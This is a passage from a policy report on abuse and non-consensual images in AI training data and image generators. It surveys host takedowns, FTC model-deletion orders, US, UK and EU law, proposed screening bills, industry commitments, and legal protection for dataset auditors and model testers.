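Before Runway withdrew the model, Stability AI had asked Hugging Face to take it down for a different reason, complaining that Runway's release was a leak of its intellectual property. According to its *Report : Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face marked the model as disputed while it waited for a formal legal request, and asked both companies to explain their positions in public. Stability AI later withdrew its complaint. Hugging Face's approach was sensible for an ownership dispute, but it would be a poor way to handle a safety complaint if publicity drew more people to the model.

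More recent events suggest that hosts still act separately. After pressure from payment processors, Civitai, another site for sharing image models, banned models designed to depict real people. Many people had used such models to make sexual images without the subject's consent. Users then uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, as 404 Media reported in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

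If the two hosts had shared a list of hashes and banned the same models, they could have blocked every unaltered copy of those models that users uploaded. That would have been worthwhile, because many people who re-upload a model have no reason to alter it until a host starts checking. But it is harder for hosts to agree on which models to ban than to agree on a photograph of abuse, which is illegal because of what it shows. A model may have both harmful and harmless uses.

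### When a regulator orders deletion

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has required companies to delete models built on data they should not have used. Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement. In 2019 the FTC ordered the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to delete any algorithms derived even partly from data it had illegally collected from Facebook users. A 2021 settlement required the photo app company Everalbum to destroy "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" improperly collected user data. Everalbum had 90 days to do so, according to the law firm Mintz (2024).

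The Everalbum order applied to face recognition technology that the company had improved with users' photos. Gesser, Rubin and Gressel quote a statement calling the order an important change of course because the FTC had previously let companies keep technology that got much of its value from improperly obtained data.

These orders avoid the hardest part of unlearning, which is measuring how much one photo influenced the weights, because using the data even in part is enough to require deletion of the whole model. But the larger the training corpus, the more is lost by deleting the model. Deleting a general-purpose generator because of a few thousand files among billions would take it away from many people who use it lawfully. Bogen and colleagues similarly consider deleting an entire model over one person's privacy request likely to be extreme. The argument for deletion is stronger when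 the files show child abuse, but deletion would harm other users just as much.

The FTC may also be less willing to use the remedy now. In 2026, Commissioner Mark Meador said that people view deleting data and algorithms as among "the more extreme measures", according to Law360. He did not rule it out, but said that a remedy has to solve the actual problem. On the same day, the FTC announced a settlement requiring two dating-app companies to stop allegedly deceptive data practices.

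Everalbum's position was different from Runway's. A regulator could name Everalbum as the company responsible, set a deadline and penalise it for keeping a copy. When a company runs a model only on its own servers, customers never receive the weights, so deleting the company's copies ends customers' access. The company can also correct the model by replacing the weights, and every customer gets the new version with their next request.

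A regulator can order the developer of an open-weight model to delete its copies and a host to close the download page. But, as with LAION's dataset, neither the developer nor the host can delete copies that people have already downloaded. Publishing a corrected version doesn't replace those copies.

A company ordered to delete its model can still train another. The order against Everalbum concerned where the data came from, not whether the company should be able to recognise faces. A company that deleted a generator because its corpus contained abuse images could remove those images and train a replacement, which might have much the same abilities. A regulator concerned about those abilities would have to test the replacement too, preferably before the company released the weights.

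## What the law requires, forbids and leaves open

Most CSAM law applies to images. An abuse image is as illegal in a training corpus as on a phone, but neither US federal law nor UK law requires developers to search a corpus for such images. Rules on trained models are newer and vary more between countries.

| Object | US federal law | UK law |
|---|---|---|
| A picture of abuse | Knowing possession is a crime, and an online provider that learns of the picture must report it | Possession is a crime, and some services must match hashes and report what they detect |
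| A training corpus | No duty to search it | No duty to search it |
| A model's weights | Probably no offence specific to weights | A new offence covers models made or adapted to create abuse images, but it was not yet in force in late August 2026 |
| A generated image | Generally illegal, though courts are considering whether the Constitution protects some private possession | Creating, possessing or sharing it is a crime |

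### Reporting and possession in the United States

Section 2258A of the federal criminal code requires a provider to report CSAM to NCMEC "as soon as reasonably possible after obtaining actual knowledge" of it (U.S. Code, *Reporting requirements of providers*, 2022). The provider does not have to search for the material. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2258A*, a large service that knowingly refuses to report can be fined up to $850,000 the first time and $1 million after that. A provider that reports a file must keep it securely for a year.

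These rules give developers a reason not to scan their training data, since a developer that never scans has no obligations under them. One that scans and confirms a match may have to report it, store it and answer for any failure to report.

The law is less clear about matches that nobody has reviewed. Only one flag in 250 was correct in Amazon's scan, and at that rate a single flag hardly amounts to actual knowledge. A company could probably delete such files without reporting them, but a court might be less sympathetic if the company had chosen not to check them to avoid having to report.

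The reporting duty covers companies that offer communication or computing services to others. A university laboratory that only trains models may fall outside it, but the laboratory still cannot legally keep abuse images. Sections 2252 and 2252A, in the same chapter of the U.S. Code, *Sexual Exploitation and Other Abuse of Children* (2022), make it a crime to knowingly possess them. Someone who downloads a few abuse images among billions of other pictures does not know they are there until a scan or a hotline identifies them.

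Section 2252A has a defence for people who had fewer than three abuse images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police, but a web-scale corpus could easily contain more. An auditor who deliberately opens suspected images would find it hard to claim ignorance. Someone who holds only an index of links does not possess the images, though knowingly sharing links to them could break other laws.

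The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025, covers intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms have had 48 hours to remove such an image after a valid request from the person shown. They must also make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. A cryptographic hash is enough to find these.

The removal duty applies to public websites and apps, mainly those that host what users post, so it does not seem to cover a developer's private training corpus. It might cover a site where users upload collections of pictures, as Academic Torrents users did with NudeNet, but the site could remove only its own copy.

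### Weights and generated images in US law

Gupta argues that weights derived from abuse images are probably legal to possess in the United States, because the main federal definition covers a "visual depiction" and weights are not one. He wants Congress to extend the law to non-visual forms of CSAM and to ban models trained primarily to create it.

The existing law may reach slightly further than he suggests. Its definition of a visual depiction includes stored data that someone can convert into an image. A prosecutor could argue that this covers a model that reliably reproduces a memorised abuse image. The argument would be much weaker for a model that can only compose new images, because its weights store no particular image.

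Generated abuse images are generally illegal, but one federal court held that the Constitution protects the private possession of some wholly AI-generated material that shows no real child. The judge dismissed the possession charge but let the other three charges continue, and the government appealed the dismissal, as Pfefferkorn explains in *Court Rules That Constitution Protects Private Possession of AI-Generated CSAM*. Prosecutors can still charge people who send such images to others.

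In October 2025, four senators introduced the ENFORCE Act, which would make the statutory penalties for creating or distributing AI-generated CSAM the same as those for other CSAM, according to the Office of Senator John Cornyn's *Cornyn, Blumenthal, Lee, Kennedy Introduce Bill to Prosecute AI-Generated CSAM* (2025). A separate bill covers the data developers use to train generative models.

### A bill on screening training data

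In July 2025, U.S. Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced the *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025*. It would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards, a year to publish a voluntary framework for finding, removing and reporting CSAM in training data. The framework would cover data that automated tools had collected from the web or elsewhere, and would apply to AI developers and specialists who prepare training data.

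In return, nobody could sue a developer or data collector for screening that followed the framework. The protection would not cover intentional misconduct, recklessness or gross negligence.

This protection may cover only civil claims, because that is what "cause of action" normally means and the bill does not mention criminal charges. The *Safe Cloud Storage Act*, which the Senate passed in May 2026, protects against both, according to BillTrack50's summary, but only for approved cloud companies that store abuse material for the police. An AI developer following the NIST framework would have less explicit protection from prosecution than those companies.

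Outside auditors might have no protection. The PROACTIV bill would cover LAION if LAION counted as a data collector, but a researcher like Thiel, who examined someone else's dataset, would probably be neither a collector nor a developer.

The sponsors' case for the bill rests partly on a doubtful premise. *Cornyn, Kim Introduce Bill to Combat AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025), from Senator John Cornyn's office, says that AI products draw on abuse images in their training data when users ask for new ones. Screening would remove those images, but a generator could still produce abuse images by combining what it had learned from lawful ones. The announcement also cites the misunderstood total of nearly half a million AI-related reports. Neither problem undermines the argument that developers should not keep pictures of abuse.

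The latest action LegiList shows for the *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* is its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

### Senator Grassley's inquiry

Congress has had more immediate influence by asking questions. In a letter to NCMEC, Grassley (2026) asked whether companies were thoroughly investigating and reporting abuse material that their AI models had used or created. He also cited NCMEC's complaint that the law does not specify what information a report must contain. In 2024, about one in ten reports contained too little information for NCMEC to work out where the offence happened or which police force should handle it.

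After NCMEC replied, Grassley opened an inquiry into eight companies that had together sent 81% of the CyberTipline's reports in 2025. Amazon's training-data reports were one of several problems. Grindr, for example, had included location information in just 4% of its reports, and TikTok had routinely reported content unrelated to child exploitation.

By August, NCMEC said that all eight companies had improved, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. X.AI had resubmitted its earlier reports with more information about users, and Amazon had begun checking matches from the public web before reporting them. The inquiry achieved substantial results without changing the law, but it could improve only the reports that companies were already sending and did nothing about developers that never search their training data.

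### Britain's offence for image generators

Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates an offence aimed at models. It will be a crime to make or adapt something for use in creating child sexual abuse images, or to possess or supply it. The definition includes programs, electronic information and online services, which is broad enough to cover both downloadable weights and a generator on a company's website. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. A company's managers can also be guilty if they consent to the company committing the offence.

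The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but the government's legislation website still marked this offence as not in force on 25 August.

Whether a model is illegal will depend on what someone made or adapted it to do. A model could be illegal even if an offender adapted it using only lawful photographs of a child. A general-purpose generator would not become illegal just because its training data contained abuse images. This test makes more sense than one based only on training data, because a model can learn to produce abuse images without being trained on any.

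The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet says the offence will not criminalise AI developers and is aimed at offenders who optimise models to create abuse images. It describes an anonymous web page, found by the IWF, that linked to models reproducing the likenesses of 128 named victims. But the Act has no general exemption for developers, so a court would still have to decide whether a particular model was made or adapted for the forbidden use.

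Someone who possesses or supplies such a model has a defence if they did not know, and had no reason to suspect, what it was for. A website that stores users' files does not commit the offence if it was unaware of the model and removes it promptly on learning of it, which is similar to ordinary takedown of pictures.

Britain has also strengthened the reporting duty. Some services where users share content must now register with the National Crime Agency and report to it any abuse material they detect, according to Digital Watch's *National Crime Agency to receive CSEA reports*. A developer's private training corpus is not such a service.

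### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's template for the summary requires them to describe how they avoided or removed illegal content, but it does not require them to compare every picture with a hash list. The summary also does not give outsiders access to the training data to check the description.

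In 2024, the Commission proposed revising the EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse so that it clearly covers AI-generated images. In its June 2025 position, the European Parliament also asked for a ban on AI systems designed or adapted primarily for child sexual abuse crimes. Like Britain's offence, this ban would depend more on a model's purpose than on its training data. Member states implement directives through their own laws, so the exact offence could differ between countries.

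*Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026) found that a provider's criminal liability for abuse images made by users can depend on the type of image, the provider's moderation policies and the model's intended purpose. It includes researchers who provide a model among those who may be at risk.

### What companies have promised

In April 2024, several AI companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Civitai, committed to Safety by Design, a set of principles from Thorn and the non-profit All Tech Is Human for preventing child sexual abuse. The companies promised to source training data responsibly, remove and report confirmed child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and keep pictures of children separate from sexual content involving adults.

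Hash matching helps remove only known CSAM. Software that separates pictures of children from adult sexual content misses some, so a company could truthfully say it had filtered its data and still have millions of pictures of children in it.

Progress is hard to judge from what has been published. Amazon reported how many possible matches it removed and how many of those were wrong, which is more useful than a general assurance. But it searched only for known CSAM.

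The principles also call for red teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce forbidden images. Mithani (2025), in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, found that few companies discuss this work publicly, possibly because they fear legal trouble. Anthropic said its own experts ran such tests but did not explain how. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell which companies have done the testing they promised.

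### Should screening be compulsory?

The best reason to make screening compulsory is that voluntary rules have the least effect on careless developers. Cornyn's office says many companies do not screen their data because the datasets are large and take a lot of computing power to process. That is a weak excuse for skipping hash matching, which costs little compared with training an image generator. A developer that scrapes billions of pictures can reasonably be expected to check them against a hash list before using or publishing them.

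Gupta proposes strict liability for anyone who releases web-scale data without vetting it, which would make publishers responsible even if they intended no harm and were not careless. This would give publishers a strong reason to screen, but the law would have to define adequate vetting. No method finds every unlisted abuse image, so a rule that punished publishers for each one left in a dataset would punish even those who had used every available tool.

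A common constitutional objection to compulsory scanning in the United States is serious for email and cloud storage but much weaker for pictures from public web pages. If the government forced companies to search customers' private files, courts might treat those companies as government agents and exclude evidence they found without a warrant. Pictures from public web pages are not private, and they rarely lead to a suspect.

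The practical objections to compulsory scanning are harder to dismiss. Small developers may have no access to hash lists and nobody trained to review the matches. Scanning could also produce many false reports. If ten companies each sent as many as Amazon did in 2025, NCMEC would receive about 11 million false reports, equal to half the total number of reports it received that year.

A limited duty could avoid most of these problems. Developers would have to check images against a current hash list before training on or releasing them, and have a person confirm any matches before reporting them. Hotlines would need enough money to do the matching and review for small developers. Such a duty would keep many known abuse images out of training data, which is reason enough to support it. Lawmakers should not present it as a way to stop models from generating new abuse images.

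### Protection for auditors and testers

Auditing a dataset and testing a model carry different legal risks, because an audit may involve handling existing abuse images while a test may create new ones. In Britain, a minister told the House of Lords in November 2025 that testers could face prosecution if they created illegal images, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). Earlier that month, the government had said it would let technology companies and child-safety charities test models before release. Some campaigners wanted it to do more, according to BBC News' *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*.

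The resulting Act lets the Secretary of State create a defence for authorised testers, but the defence does not exist until the necessary regulations are in place. Authorised testers would have to follow safety conditions and could face a criminal fine for seriously breaching them, according to a UK government policy paper. The defence can also cover tests for extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent (Hanson, 2025, *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*). It is less clear whether checking a training corpus would count as testing technology.

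The United States has no equivalent federal protection. Arkansas exempts adversarial testing from its possession law, but testers there can still face federal charges. Pfefferkorn told Mithani that testers are working "with one hand tied behind their backs", because offenders do not follow the same restrictions. David Rust-Smith, an engineer at Thorn, said legal uncertainty keeps Thorn from doing more of its own testing. When one of its detection models performs badly, the team has to wait for feedback from partners who can lawfully review the images.

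Opponents of an exemption for safety researchers worry that offenders could pose as researchers to avoid prosecution. Pfefferkorn suggests protecting only a particular company's employees and contractors. This would make the exemption harder to abuse, but it would leave out independent researchers, whose findings companies cannot suppress. Britain, which authorises testers individually, could include them if the government were willing to approve people who criticise the industry.

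Pfefferkorn has also met political resistance from people who think legal protection would help big technology companies that deserve punishment. But a narrow exemption could cover only the testing, and the law could still hold a company responsible for ignoring the results or releasing an unsafe model.

Congress could create a lasting exemption. The Justice Department could act faster by promising not to prosecute careful testers, much as it did for good-faith security researchers in 2022, but a later administration could withdraw the promise. Testers can learn a good deal from lawful stand-ins, as Creţu and colleagues did with images of children wearing glasses. An exemption should therefore cover only tests for which no adequate stand-in exists, and it should set strict rules for storing and destroying any illegal images.

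### Intimate images of adults

An analyst can often tell from a picture that it shows child abuse. But an intimate picture of an adult may be lawful or illegal depending on whether the person agreed to its publication, and the file and its hash are the same either way. Someone may also have agreed to share a picture with a partner but not with the public, or to publish it but not to have an AI company train on it.

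British law on generators reflects this difference. Under a separate section of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, it is a crime to make or supply a tool that a reasonable person would think was for creating fake intimate images of people. A developer has a defence if it took all reasonable steps to prevent people from using the tool without the consent of the person shown, but the Act does not list those steps.

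The offence for child abuse generators has no such defence, because a child's consent cannot make the images lawful. It also covers possessing a tool, while the adult offence covers only making, adapting and supplying one. The maximum sentence is five years, compared with three for the adult offence. Creating a fake intimate image of an adult without consent has been a separate offence since 6 February 2026, when the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* brought it into force.

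A developer can check training data against a list such as StopNCII's to find pictures that someone objects to, and can delete any match without investigating whether the person in it once consented. But a picture's absence from the list does not show that the person agreed to its use. Many people do not know that their intimate pictures are online, and others have never heard of the service.

A classifier cannot fill this gap, because it can detect nudity but not consent. A developer that wants to avoid training on non-consensual images has to either obtain pictures from sources that can document permission or leave out explicit pictures.
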